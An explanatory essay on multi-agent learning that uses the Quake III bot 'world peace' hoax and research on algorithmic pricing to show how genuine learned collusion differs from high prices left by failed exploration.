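# Telling learned cooperation from failed learning when AI agents stop competing

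## What it means for learning agents to stop competing

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, adapt to one another in a shared environment. Their interests often conflict, as when two pricing programs sell rival products or two game-playing programs can win only at each other's expense. Developers expect such agents to compete, and mostly they do, but sometimes they stop. Pricing programs settle on high prices, players in a combat game leave each other alone, and programs that practise against their own copies drift into draws. This looks like cooperation, and it may be, but it may also be that the agents never learned to compete properly. The two are hard to tell apart because both kinds of agent can behave identically as long as nothing disturbs them.

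A story about a video game shows how readily people take one for the other.

### The Quake III bots

Quake III Arena is a shooting game that id Software released in 1999. Players collect weapons and score by killing one another in a closed arena, and those who die come back and carry on. Computer-controlled players, called bots, can take the place of people. In 2011 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan wrote that they had set up a server in about 2007 with 16 bots fighting each other, and then forgotten about it. Four years later, according to the user, the bots had stopped fighting and were just standing there.

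The fullest retelling is HuffPost UK's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War*. Each bot supposedly had a 512-megabyte file of learned tactics, 8 gigabytes in all. The bots stayed still when the poster changed the map, and they turned to watch when the poster joined the game and walked around. When the poster fired a gun, all the bots ran for the nearest weapons and killed the poster's character, and the server crashed.

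The story reached the press in July 2013, under headlines such as PCR's *Game's bots evolved to do absolutely nothing after four years* (2013). Few of the journalists vouched for it. Tamblyn, in the gadget magazine T3, reserved judgement. HuffPost UK warned that it might be a hoax, then added an update saying it had received a tip that the original post was a joke. But the retellings all assumed that these bots learn as they play, and nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

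The bots in Quake III Arena do not learn, at least not in the way the story requires. Jean-Paul van Waveren wrote them for id Software, as Sanglard recounts in *Quake 3 Source Code Review*, and later made them the subject of a university thesis. *The Quake III Arena Bot* (van Waveren, 2001) describes a bot's character as a list of preset values for traits such as aim, aggression and "vengefulness", the likelihood that it takes revenge. The bot scores its weapons using hand-written tables and picks the one with the highest score. When an enemy is in range, for instance, the lightning gun's score rises from 70 to 80 as the bot's ammunition goes from 50 to 200. The bot uses no neural network to choose weapons or items. It does keep track of things such as its position and the enemies it can see, and perhaps people took this for learning. But its character stays fixed during play, and van Waveren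 states that the same bot will be equally skilled every time someone chooses it. According to his manual for people who wanted to make their own bots, written under the pseudonym Mr Elusive (2000), the designer defines a character beforehand in four files.

Van Waveren also describes a "genetic selection" tool that makes bots fight duels, mixes the winners' preference tables, adds small random changes and gives the result to a loser. This is a kind of learning process, which raises the question of whether it could have produced a truce.

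The published source code makes this very hard to believe. In Debian's *ai_main.c*, part of the copy of the game that the Debian software project distributes, breeding stays off unless the operator names a character to breed. Switching it on forces the server into one-on-one matches, so 16 bots could not have stood about in the arena together. It changes only the bots' preferences for items, and it ranks each bot by this formula:

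rank = 2 × kills − deaths

Two bots that kill each other ten times apiece both get a rank of 10, while two that don't fight both get 0, so the only process in the game that resembles learning favours fighting. That process would also stall in a truce. Debian's *g_main.c* runs the breeding step only when a level ends, and a level cannot end on its time limit while the two leading scores are tied, as they would be if no bot had killed another. As for the enormous files of tactics, the function that should save a bred bot's preferences to disk does nothing in Debian's *be_ai_goal.c*, because every line of it has been disabled. That file comes from a later project's copy of the same bot library.

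This doesn't rule out a heavily modified server, but people who wanted Quake III bots to learn had to add the learning themselves. In a thesis on the game's capture-the-flag mode, Gerrits trained neural networks for a team of bots, and the networks outperformed the hand-written tables. The AI company DeepMind later trained 30 agents on the same mode by having them compete against one another, as described in PCGamesN's *Google trained AI for four years to beat the best Quake 3*.

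### Four explanations of an apparent peace

Suppose that someone really did find 16 learning bots standing still. What would explain it?

The bots might have learned strategies that make staying peaceful score better than shooting. Each bot would hold its fire because the others would attack any bot that shot, and a bot fighting all the others scores badly. The end of the 4chan story, where everybody attacked the shooter after one shot, is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A vengeful character in van Waveren's design hits back because the designer gave it a high value for revenge, and it would do so whether or not fear of revenge had kept the others from shooting earlier.

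Agents might also stop competing because the game gives competent players nothing to fight about. Two people who play noughts and crosses well will draw every time without agreeing to. HuffPost UK's explanation, that the bots had found giving up violence to be the only way to survive, depends on the game being of this kind, with a reward for staying alive. Quake III rewards kills and returns the dead to play, so a bot that stands still forever is safe but not doing well.

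Agents may also stop competing because of a learning failure, in which training ends in behaviour that an agent could improve on by its own objective, given what the others do. For example, bots that begin with terrible aim may stop attacking because every attack they start goes badly. Their aim may improve later, perhaps from practice on moving targets, but by then none of them attacks any more, so none finds out that a bot surrounded by idle neighbours could double its score by shooting them.

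Finally, something may be broken. Graeme Devine, who designed the game, offered this explanation when Crookes (2013) asked about the story in *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace?* Devine said that the bots might not have found peace and that "they may be blind," because computers store fractional numbers with limited precision, and as a running count grows very large, the remaining precision becomes useless.

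A bug of this general kind did exist. *Map cycle breaks on empty or bot only servers* (Noordhuis, 2007) reported it in March 2007, about when the poster claimed to have started the server. A server with only bots on it would finish a match, then stay indefinitely in the interval before the next one because the program was waiting for a human player to signal readiness. The bug does not match the details of the post (the bots turning to look, the stroll among them), and nobody has shown that it inspired the joke. But it is a documented case of Quake III bots that stopped fighting because of a mistake in a few lines of code.

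A broken reward, like broken software, can keep agents from competing. If a programmer deducts points for using ammunition but forgets to award any for kills, a bot that never shoots has learned the coded task perfectly. It has failed only if judged by the objective the programmer intended. Much confusion about agents that "refuse" to compete comes from mixing up the coded and intended objectives.

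### A market with two prices

A simpler example than the arena helps define "making peace pay" precisely. Two sellers offer the same product. Each chooses a high or low price without seeing the other's choice. The table gives their profits, with seller A's first.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A charges low | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A best response is the choice that earns a player most, given what the other player does. If B charges high, A's best response is to charge low and take the whole market, earning 5 instead of 3. If B charges low, A's best response is still to charge low, earning 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B, so both charge low. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because each is a best response to the other. Neither seller gains by changing alone, though both would earn 3 instead of 1 if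 both charged high. Economists call the price in such an outcome the static Nash price, "static" because only the current period counts. It is the benchmark for competition, and any price above it is supracompetitive.

This changes in a repeated game, where the same players meet repeatedly and can base what they do today on what happened before. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the future matters to a player. A profit of 1 next period counts as δ today, a profit of 1 the period after counts as δ², and so on. A seller with δ = 0 cares only about the current sale.

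Now let each seller follow a rule that Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives as a simple example of collusion. Start with the high price. Keep it as long as everyone has charged it in every past period. If anyone has ever gone lower, charge the low price from then on. A seller who sticks to the rule earns 3 every period, which is worth

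3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A seller who undercuts earns 5 once and then 1 in every later period, which is worth

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Sticking to the rule is worth at least as much as undercutting whenever δ ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.9, they are worth 30 and 14 respectively. With δ = 0.2, the figures are 3.75 and 5.25, so a seller does better by undercutting. The threat is also believable, because once one seller charges the low price permanently, the other's best response is to charge it too. Repetition makes the high price possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two sellers who always charge the low price are also in equilibrium, at any δ.

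Harrington, an economist who works on cartels, bases his definition of collusion on this logic. Firms collude when they use strategies that make their treatment of a rival depend on its earlier prices, rewarding it for keeping to the high price and punishing it for leaving. The punishment can be a short price war followed by a return to high prices. Collusion in this sense produces high prices, but they can also arise without it. Harrington gives the example of a government that imposes a minimum price above the competitive level, which makes every firm charge a supracompetitive price without colluding.

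The definition is sensible, but it depends on a punishment that an observer will not normally see. When both sellers follow the rule, the market record contains only high prices. These prices are play on the path, meaning what happens when everyone carries on as usual. The punishment is off the path, meaning it happens only after someone departs from settled behaviour, and because the threat works, nobody departs. Two sellers who inflexibly charge the high price whatever happens would produce the same record. Yet against an inflexible rival, a seller with δ = 0.9 could charge the low price forever and collect 5 a period, worth 50, while the high price brings only 30. The best-response gain, the amount an agent could add by playing optimally against what the other actually does, is therefore 20 against an inflexible rival in this market and zero against one who follows Harrington's rule.

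### How a program learns a price

Nobody need write a strategy like Harrington's into a pricing program. Much of the research uses Q-learning, a method in which a program starts out knowing nothing about the market and works from its own profits. For every situation s and every action a it keeps a number, Q(s, a), its current estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that situation. In the small market, an action is a price. The situation can be the pair of prices from the period before, which is the set-up that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, use for programs with a one-period memory. After each sale the program revises one estimate:

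Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the profit the program has just made, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate. Suppose both sellers charged a high price last time, and a program with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9 estimates the value of cutting its price at 20. It cuts, earns 5, and reaches a situation where its highest estimate is 10. The bracket comes to 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so the estimate for cutting falls from 20 to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 14 = 19.4. If the rival punishes price cuts, this estimate will eventually fall below the one for keeping the price high, so a program can learn to avoid undercutting without any explicit representation of a threat.

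The formula changes only the entry for the price the program charged, so the program learns nothing about the prices it did not try. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse in order to learn more about it. In a common scheme, the program chooses at random at first, then does so less and less often, until it always takes the action with the highest estimate.

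This works well for one learner in a stable environment, given enough exploration. It is harder with two learners, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. A program may have tried the low price while its rival was also charging a low price, and recorded a poor result. If the rival has since moved to the high price, that estimate is now wrong. The program can correct it only by trying the low price again, which it may never do if it has stopped exploring.

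Self-play trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents are only as varied as the agent. It is a powerful method, and DeepMind's Quake III agents learned to beat strong human players by fighting one another. But if all the copies stop attacking at about the same time, none of them meets an attacker again, and training no longer tests what they learned about defence or easy targets.

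### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues apply Harrington's definition to learning programs and distinguish genuine from spurious collusion, a distinction that much of the later argument depends on. Collusion is genuine when the programs keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation that makes it unprofitable, as happened in the group's own earlier pricing experiments. It is spurious when a cut would be profitable but the programs fail to make it, "missing opportunities to earn more," as Calvano and colleagues put it. Spurious collusion is thus a learning failure that looks like a cartel, and customers pay the same in either case.

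The clearest examples of the spurious kind come from markets where the genuine kind cannot exist. If the programs have no memory, neither can react to what the other charged last time, so neither can punish the other. If δ is close to zero, punishment is possible but pointless, because each program gives almost no weight to next period's profit. In both cases the only equilibrium is the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues show that Q-learning programs can still settle well above that price, depending on how they explore. A reward-punishment scheme does not explain these high prices.

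Most real cases offer no such shortcut, because the programs have memories and are patient, so genuine collusion is at least possible. One then has to look at what the agents would do in situations that never arise once their play has settled. Asking "Are they cooperating?" is too loose, because it combines three questions that can have different answers.

Harrington's rule responds to what other sellers do, unlike the inflexible seller's. But responding is not enough for collusion. Two sellers with δ = 0.2 could follow Harrington's rule exactly and punish every price cut, yet each would still do better by cutting, because they are too impatient for the punishment to deter them.

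One test is whether any agent could raise its profit by deviating. If none could, the agents may still have no response to deviations at all. Sellers who always charge the competitive price and never react to anything have nothing to gain by changing it, and neither do sellers at a legal minimum price, since the law stops them from going lower. If at least one agent could earn more by deviating, this points to a learning failure, provided that the reward in the code is the one its designers intended.

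Agents that have trained together may depend on habits that only they share, so cooperation that collapses with a new partner could still have been genuine with the old one. Suppose one pair of sellers has settled on a price of 8 and another pair on 7, and every seller punishes any departure from its usual price. The collusion within each pair is genuine, but if a seller from the first pair is matched with one from the second, each treats the other's normal price as a breach and a price war starts at once. By contrast, two inflexible sellers from different training runs, which charge high prices whatever their rivals do, would continue to do so when matched, although either could gain by undercutting. Harrington notes that a collusive strategy serves a firm's interests only if the firm believes that its rivals have adopted one too, and a seller from another training run may well not have.

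## Cooperation held in place by reward and punishment

Game theorists call Harrington's rule grim trigger, because a single price cut ends the high price for good. Few cartels need such a harsh punishment, but the rule is a useful benchmark. If permanent low prices would not deter a seller from undercutting, a shorter period of the same low prices won't either.

### How patient the sellers must be

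The calculation for the market with two prices carries over to other markets. Let πM be a firm's profit per period when all firms charge the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, and let πN be its profit at the static Nash price. Let πD be the most it can earn in one period by undercutting rivals that are still charging the monopoly price. Under grim trigger, a firm gains nothing by undercutting if

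πM / (1 − δ) ≥ πD + δ · πN / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (πD − πM) / (πD − πN).

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from undercutting, and the bottom is the drop in the cheat's profit once the punishment begins. With profits of 3 from cooperating, 5 from undercutting and 1 during punishment, the formula gives (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2, as before.

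Much of the research on pricing algorithms uses a slightly more realistic market, in which two firms sell similar but not identical products. Firm 1's sales depend on both prices:

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [ e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1 ]

The 2 is the quality of each product, the 4 sets how readily customers switch to the cheaper one, and the 1 at the end allows for customers who buy neither. Economists call this logit demand. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁. The formula gives these figures:

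| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's share of customers | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the static Nash price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 47% | 0.2229 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 36% | 0.3375 |
| Firm 1 makes its best one-period cut | 1.66 | 1.92 | 62% | 0.4117 |

The threshold is therefore (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. Researchers usually set δ at 0.95, so collusion is easily feasible. At that value, keeping to the monopoly price is worth 6.75, compared with 4.65 for undercutting.

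Grim trigger is much harsher than this market requires. A seller that cuts its price gains 0.0742. One period back at the static Nash price costs it 0.1146, or 0.1089 after discounting at δ = 0.95, so a single period of punishment is enough to deter the cut, as it would be at any δ above about 0.65. A more forgiving strategy also lets sellers recover from mistakes. If two sellers follow grim trigger and one cuts its price by mistake, they lose the high price for good, and a program that explores makes such mistakes all the time.

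A program that remembers only the previous period can still punish for one period and then return to cooperating. The usual strategy for this is win-stay, lose-shift, which some researchers call Pavlov. In a market with two prices, each seller charges the high price if both charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise. If one seller undercuts the other, their prices differ, so both sellers, including the one that undercut, charge the low price in the next period. Their prices then match, so both return to the high price.

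This rule doesn't work in every market. In the market with profits of 3, 5 and 1, a price cut gains 2 and one period of punishment loses 2δ, which is less than 2 for every δ below 1. Two periods of punishment would be enough if δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ is about 0.62 or more. Whether a strategy is genuine collusion therefore depends on the market's profits as well as the strategy.

### What the pricing programs learned

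Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put Q-learning programs into the logit market to test whether they would discover strategies of this kind by trial and error. Earlier experiments had mostly recorded the prices or quantities that programs arrived at, which left a puzzle. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learners held back output, which raises prices, but punishment could not explain why they held back even more when they had no memory and no interest in future profit.

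Each program in the 2020 experiment chose from 15 evenly spaced prices, running from 1.43, just below the static Nash price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. It remembered both firms' prices from the period before and nothing else. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations, with 15 possible prices in each, so a program had 3,375 values to learn. Calvano and colleagues started each value at what the price would earn against a rival that chose at random. In period t, a program explored with probability

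ε = e^(−βt),

where a larger β makes exploration fade faster. In the setting they examined most closely, β was 0.000004 and the learning rate α was 0.15. A program with that β still picks its price at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2 percent of the time after a million. By chance alone it tries each price in each situation about 20 times.

They also varied α and β over a grid of 10,000 combinations and ran 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after about 400,000 periods when the programs explored little and several million when they explored a lot. The average in the middle of the grid was 850,000 periods, which would be almost a century if each period lasted an hour.

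By then they were charging well above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues measure this by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − πN) / (πM − πN),

which is 0 at the static Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. It ranged from 70 to 90 percent across the grid. In the closely studied setting it was 85 percent, or a profit of about 0.32 per firm. The programs reached these profits in different ways. In 28 percent of the sessions both settled on one constant price, and in another 37 percent each kept to a constant price of its own. The rest ended in price cycles, mostly of two periods.

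High profits could still have come from two programs that had missed an easy way to earn more. To check, Calvano and colleagues held one program's strategy fixed and calculated the best possible reply to it, then did the same for the other. In half of the sessions in the closely studied setting, both programs were already playing a best reply on the path. The average loss from falling short of a best reply was 0.2 percent of profit, and it never exceeded 1.2 percent anywhere on the grid. Some of that loss arose only because the programs had 15 prices to choose from and the ideal price lay between two of them. The programs did worse off the path, in situations they had seldom visited. They almost never had the best reply to every situation, but the average loss there was still below 2 percent.

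The programs also competed when they had no reason to cooperate. As Calvano and colleagues lowered δ, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent at δ = 0.35, just under the grim-trigger threshold. Up to 12 of those 16 points may be an artefact, because the exact Nash price was not among the 15 available prices and the programs may have rounded up. Programs with no memory earned only slightly more than rounding would explain. The results don't match theory perfectly, because the profit gain rose slightly again as δ fell further. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a low δ interferes with learning by giving new information more weight. The group's 2023 paper showed that the result for programs without memory depends on how they explore.

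### The response to a forced cut

The most direct evidence comes from a forced-deviation test. Calvano and colleagues let a trained pair of programs settle, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. After that, they returned control to the program and observed how the pair behaved.

In sessions where both programs had settled on 1.78, the most common shared price, when one program cut to 1.74, the other dropped to about 1.55 in the next period. The program that had made the cut also dropped to about 1.55, although it was free to choose again and had not yet seen its rival react. Deeper cuts brought almost the same response, a drop of about 13 percent by the rival. Prices usually returned to their starting level after five to seven periods. The cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent. Across all sessions in this setting, the most tempting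 one-period cut was unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time.

This is a milder punishment than grim trigger, which never appeared in the experiment. Prices stayed above 1.47 even at the lowest point of the price war. Calvano and colleagues think that exploration eliminates grim trigger, because one program eventually cuts its price at random, and a pair using grim trigger then stays at low prices until more random choices move it away from them. In 92 percent of sessions, the trained pair returned to its usual prices from every one of the 225 possible starting points.

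Calvano and colleagues conclude that this is genuine collusion, for several reasons. The programs price competitively when punishment is impossible or pointless, so they are able to compete. When punishment is possible, they price high and punish price cuts enough to make them unprofitable. Harsher punishments go with higher profits across the grid, with a correlation of 0.76.

The response to small cuts seems to me to be the hardest part to explain in any other way.

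If the programs were merely drifting back to a resting point, a cut from 1.78 to 1.74 should not send both of them down to 1.55, but the extra drop makes sense as part of a punishment. Other economists have since disputed how much a forced cut can prove, but the best-reply calculation supports the same conclusion without relying on the forced cut. Only half of the pairs were strictly in equilibrium, though the programs in the other pairs could have earned very little more by changing strategy.

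The result held under most of the changes Calvano and colleagues made to the market. The profit gain was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four, and it stayed at 70 percent when the programs could choose from 100 prices. The exception was a market that an extra firm entered and left at random. There the profit gain fell below 60 percent, fewer than a tenth of the sessions reached equilibrium, and a sizeable share of price cuts paid off. Prices were still far above the competitive level, so some of the high prices must have come from poor learning. The strategies were also specific to each pair, since profits collapsed at first when programs were paired with new partners.

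### Other markets and faster learners

Two pricing programs rarely change their prices at the same moment, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had them take turns. The firms sold identical products, and each program saw only its rival's current price and chose from seven prices. Of 1,000 runs, 667 ended in what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, where profits exceed a competitive benchmark and each program plays a best reply to the other. In 241 of these, the programs earned the highest possible joint profit. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in those 241 runs, a short price war followed and left that program worse off. In each run, the price then returned to the monopoly level in a single step.

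With 25 prices instead of seven, almost no run ended in equilibrium. Prices repeatedly fell in small steps and then jumped. The same program always raised its price first and took the loss, while the other waited and earned more. Klein found that the high earner was playing a best reply, but the low earner could have increased its profit by playing differently. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark. The same algorithm in the same market thus produced genuine collusion with seven prices, but something closer to a learning failure with 25.

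Fluctuating demand could also upset collusion, because the incentive to undercut is strongest when there are many customers to win. In one variant of the 2020 experiment, demand fluctuated and the programs had no information about its current state. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to 80 percent, or to 70 percent with larger swings. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) gave Q-learning programs the state of demand before they set their prices. At high discount factors, they charged the same supracompetitive price whether demand was high or low, which Ye attributes to collusive strategies.

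The strategies in these experiments are hard to read because a table of 225 situations is hard to summarize. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) made them easier to read by using a market with only six prices, from 0 to 5. Sixty customers buy from the cheapest seller as long as it charges no more than 4. If two sellers both charge 4, each earns 120. A seller that cuts its price to 3 takes all the customers and earns 180, a gain of 60. At the competitive price of 1, each seller earns 30, so one round of punishment means a loss of 90, or 85.5 when discounted at δ = 0.95. Because this loss is larger than the gain, win-stay, lose-shift should be enough to hold the price at 4.

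The programs learned this strategy most often. Across all the settings in Werner's grid, about 34 percent of two-firm programs had some version of it, as did all of the 100 best performers. Another 31 percent punished for longer, and none learned grim trigger. At the learning settings that produced the best performer, the average price was 3.97, and in 81 percent of runs the programs' strategies made deviations unprofitable. People playing the same game in Werner's laboratory reached an average price of 2.84 by their third attempt.

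Three-firm markets look less like collusion. The average price was 2.26, and 38 percent of the programs at the best performer's settings had a strategy Werner calls myopic, which involves no punishment. Price cuts are also harder to deter. Three sellers at a price of 4 earn 80 each, so a seller that cuts to 3 gains 100, while one round at the competitive price costs it only 60. Slightly over half of the 100 best performers had learned longer punishments, most of them specific to the rivals they had trained with.

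All these programs learn slowly, because Q-learning updates one value at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning method. One neural network sets prices and another estimates their long-run value, so a single sale also changes the estimates for similar prices. In the logit market, pairs of these programs could reach collusive outcomes within 50,000 periods, which is still about six years at one period an hour.

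The collusion was less consistent than in 2020. Over 100 runs the profit gain averaged about 30 percent, below the 40 percent that two firms would earn by choosing prices at random. Frick forced each program to make its most tempting one-period price cut, and only 36 percent of the cuts were unprofitable. After the unprofitable cuts, the rival punished for one period and prices then gradually recovered. The profitable cuts typically gained hundredths of a percent. Overlooking so small a gain is hardly a failure to learn, but a punishment that leaves a cut profitable doesn't deter it.

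The share of unprofitable price cuts can be misleading on its own. It was higher early in training, at 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A cut from the static Nash price loses money even if nobody punishes it, so the test is evidence of collusion only when prices are high. Frick also tried another deep learning method, proximal policy optimisation. It reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, much higher and faster than soft actor-critic, but it charged high prices unconditionally, so the pair that looked most like a cartel did not rely on punishment.

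### Learned reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma

Simulations can show that programs end up with win-stay, lose-shift, but not why. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved how it can happen for two copies of a Q-learner that share one table of values and remember one round. They start out always defecting, which in a market means always charging the low price. The proof requires that

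δ > (πD − πM) / (πM − πN),

which is the condition for one period of punishment to outweigh the gain from a cut. It also requires optimistic starting values, higher than defection can actually deliver.

For example, suppose the profit from joint high prices in the two-price market is 4 instead of 3, so that the condition becomes δ > 1/3, and δ is 0.6. Suppose also that after a round of low prices, the programs value another low price at 5 and a high price at 4, and that after a round of high prices, they value a low price at 7 and a high price at 6. They therefore begin by charging the low price whatever happened before.

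But low prices forever are worth only 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so each round of low prices reduces the estimate of 5. Once it drops below 4, both programs switch to the high price. After high prices, their estimates still favor the low price, so for a while they alternate. Alternating is also worth less than estimated, so the 7 falls towards 5.3. When it drops below 6, the programs stay at the high price, and the estimated value of doing so rises towards 10. They now charge the high price after any round in which their prices matched and the low price after any other round, a rule called win-stay, lose-shift.

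In this version, which has no exploration, two copies that share a table always charge the same price, so they never experience a round in which one undercuts the other. They are ready to punish undercutting only because they began by charging low in every situation and nothing ever changed that part of the table. Bertrand and colleagues also prove the result with exploration, where one copy sometimes undercuts the other by chance, so the copies have to remain ready to punish after experiencing such rounds. In both versions, when the condition holds, the outcome passes the best-response test because neither player can gain by deviating in any situation, including after a deviation. The programs also started out defecting, so a failure to learn to defect can't explain their cooperation.

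High starting values had a similar effect in the 2020 pricing experiment. When Calvano and colleagues set them all high and switched exploration off, the programs colluded almost perfectly. High starting values still make a program explore, because each price it tries turns out to be worth less than its starting value, so it tries another.

Another line of research gives agents a reason to cooperate by letting them influence what the other player learns. Two ordinary learners often end up defecting against each other. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues designed a learner that calculates how its behaviour will change the other player's next learning step, then adjusts itself to steer that step. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that the weakness of this approach is that the learner has to assume a particular learning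 rule for the other player. If both players are steering, each is wrong about how the other learns.

Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate with one another without any such calculation. The agents are sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game and can adapt to it during play without changing their weights. They played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple fixed players, each defined by its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing, so they had to work it out from the other player's moves.

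To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. An agent trained only against the fixed players learned to recognise each one and switch to the best reply within a single game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, behaving so that the frozen agent's best reply was to cooperate on unfair terms, and it took the larger share. When they then trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative over time.

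Two control experiments show that these agents could learn to defect. The agents ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues revealed the other player's identity at the start of each game, and again when the agents trained only against another learning agent. If they had been unable to discover defection, giving them more information would not have fixed that. The best-reply test is also evidence against failed learning, since an agent that cooperated by habit would not adapt to each fixed player. However, that test used agents trained only with fixed players. Forcing a defection within a pair that learned to cooperate in the mixed population would give more direct evidence about such pairs.

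## High prices left by insufficient exploration

The pricing programs of 2020 tried each price in each situation about 20 times before their behavior stabilized, so they had a fair chance to learn what a price cut would earn. A program that explores less may never learn this. It can then keep a high price indefinitely, without any threat of retaliation, only because it has wrongly estimated what a lower price would earn.

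### How a learner gets stuck

Suppose two sellers offer identical products that cost 1 to make. Buyers want one unit in total each period and will pay up to 2 for it. They all go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. Each seller leaves its pricing to a Q-learning program with no memory and no interest in future profit, so the update reduces to

Q(a) ← (1 − α) · Q(a) + α · r,

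where r is again the latest profit, and only the estimate for the price charged changes.

Both programs now charge 1.80. Each sells half a unit at a margin of 0.80 and earns 0.40. If one of them cut its price to 1.73, it would take the whole market and earn 0.73, and its rival could not punish the cut because it has no memory. But the program's estimated profit at 1.73 is only 0.30, so it stays at 1.80.

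That estimate was once reasonable. Suppose it started at 1.18, with α = 0.1, and the program charged 1.73 thirteen times early in training, when its rival charged less. It sold nothing each time, so each attempt cut the estimate by a tenth, leaving 1.18 × 0.9¹³ = 0.30. Then the rival raised its price to 1.80, and the estimate became out of date. The program could correct it only by charging 1.73 again, but it won't, because it always charges the price with the highest estimate.

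The program would switch only after three random tries. The first would earn 0.73 and raise the estimate to 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.343, still below 0.40. The second would raise it to 0.382 and the third to 0.417. With α = 0.3, one try would be enough. How much exploration a program needs therefore depends on how fast it learns and how wrong its estimates are.

This counts as a learning failure under the best-response test, because either program could raise its profit from 0.40 to 0.73 by lowering its price one step.

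### Learning from prices not charged

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, showed how easily insufficient exploration can leave prices high. Their two sellers have a cost of 2, face buyers who pay up to 10, and choose from 100 prices. The static Nash price is 2.03 or 2.13, just above cost. The pricing programs have no memory and give no weight to future profit, so collusion is impossible.

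Asker and colleagues started every estimate between 10 and 20, although no price can earn more than 8 in this market. This optimistic initialisation makes the programs explore without random choices, because every price they try earns less than its estimate.

When the programs updated only the price they had charged, prices in all 100 runs ended far above the competitive level, with a median of 8.34 and a minimum of 5.06. In one run that Asker and colleagues trace in detail, neither program earned more than its estimate until period 1,119. The program that did so then kept its price while its rival, which was selling nothing, tried others. The two programs charged the same price 22 times before they both charged 8.89 in period 1,645 and stayed there. Each was earning about 3.45, which was more than either program's estimate for any other price, although either could have earned 6.79 by cutting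 its price to 8.79.

The arithmetic also helps explain why the programs stop at high prices. They stop searching at a shared price only if half the market at that price earns more than they estimate for any other price. For the search to end at 8.89, the other estimates have to fall only to 3.45, but for it to end at 3.00, they would have to fall to 0.50. The programs will usually have met at a higher price long before that.

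Asker and colleagues then let the programs calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and update all the estimates at once. All 100 runs reached 2.13, after about 105 periods instead of several thousand. In the example with 1.80 and 1.73, such a program would raise its estimate for 1.73 to 0.417 in three periods without charging that price.

Few real sellers know enough about demand to do this exactly. So Asker and colleagues also tried a version that uses only its own costs and sales and the assumption that raising a price never increases sales. If this program sells nothing at 1.73, the assumption implies that it would have sold nothing at 1.80 either, so it lowers both estimates. The median price was again 2.13, though the highest was 3.84. This rule works mainly by ruling out high prices early. It would not help a program already stuck at 1.80.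 Such a program sells half a unit, which implies only that 1.73 would earn at least 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.365.

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023), the longer version of the work, proves that programs that update only their estimate for the price they chose can settle on any price on the list, if their starting estimates vary enough. Programs that ignore the future and correctly update their estimates for every price can settle only on a static Nash price. When programs of the first kind settle, they are in what economists call an experience-based equilibrium, in which each program's estimates are accurate for the prices it keeps charging but may be wrong for the others, as long as those look worse.

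Adding sellers makes it harder for them all to reach the same price. With three sellers, 71.5 percent of runs ended above the static Nash price, compared with 19.9 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten.

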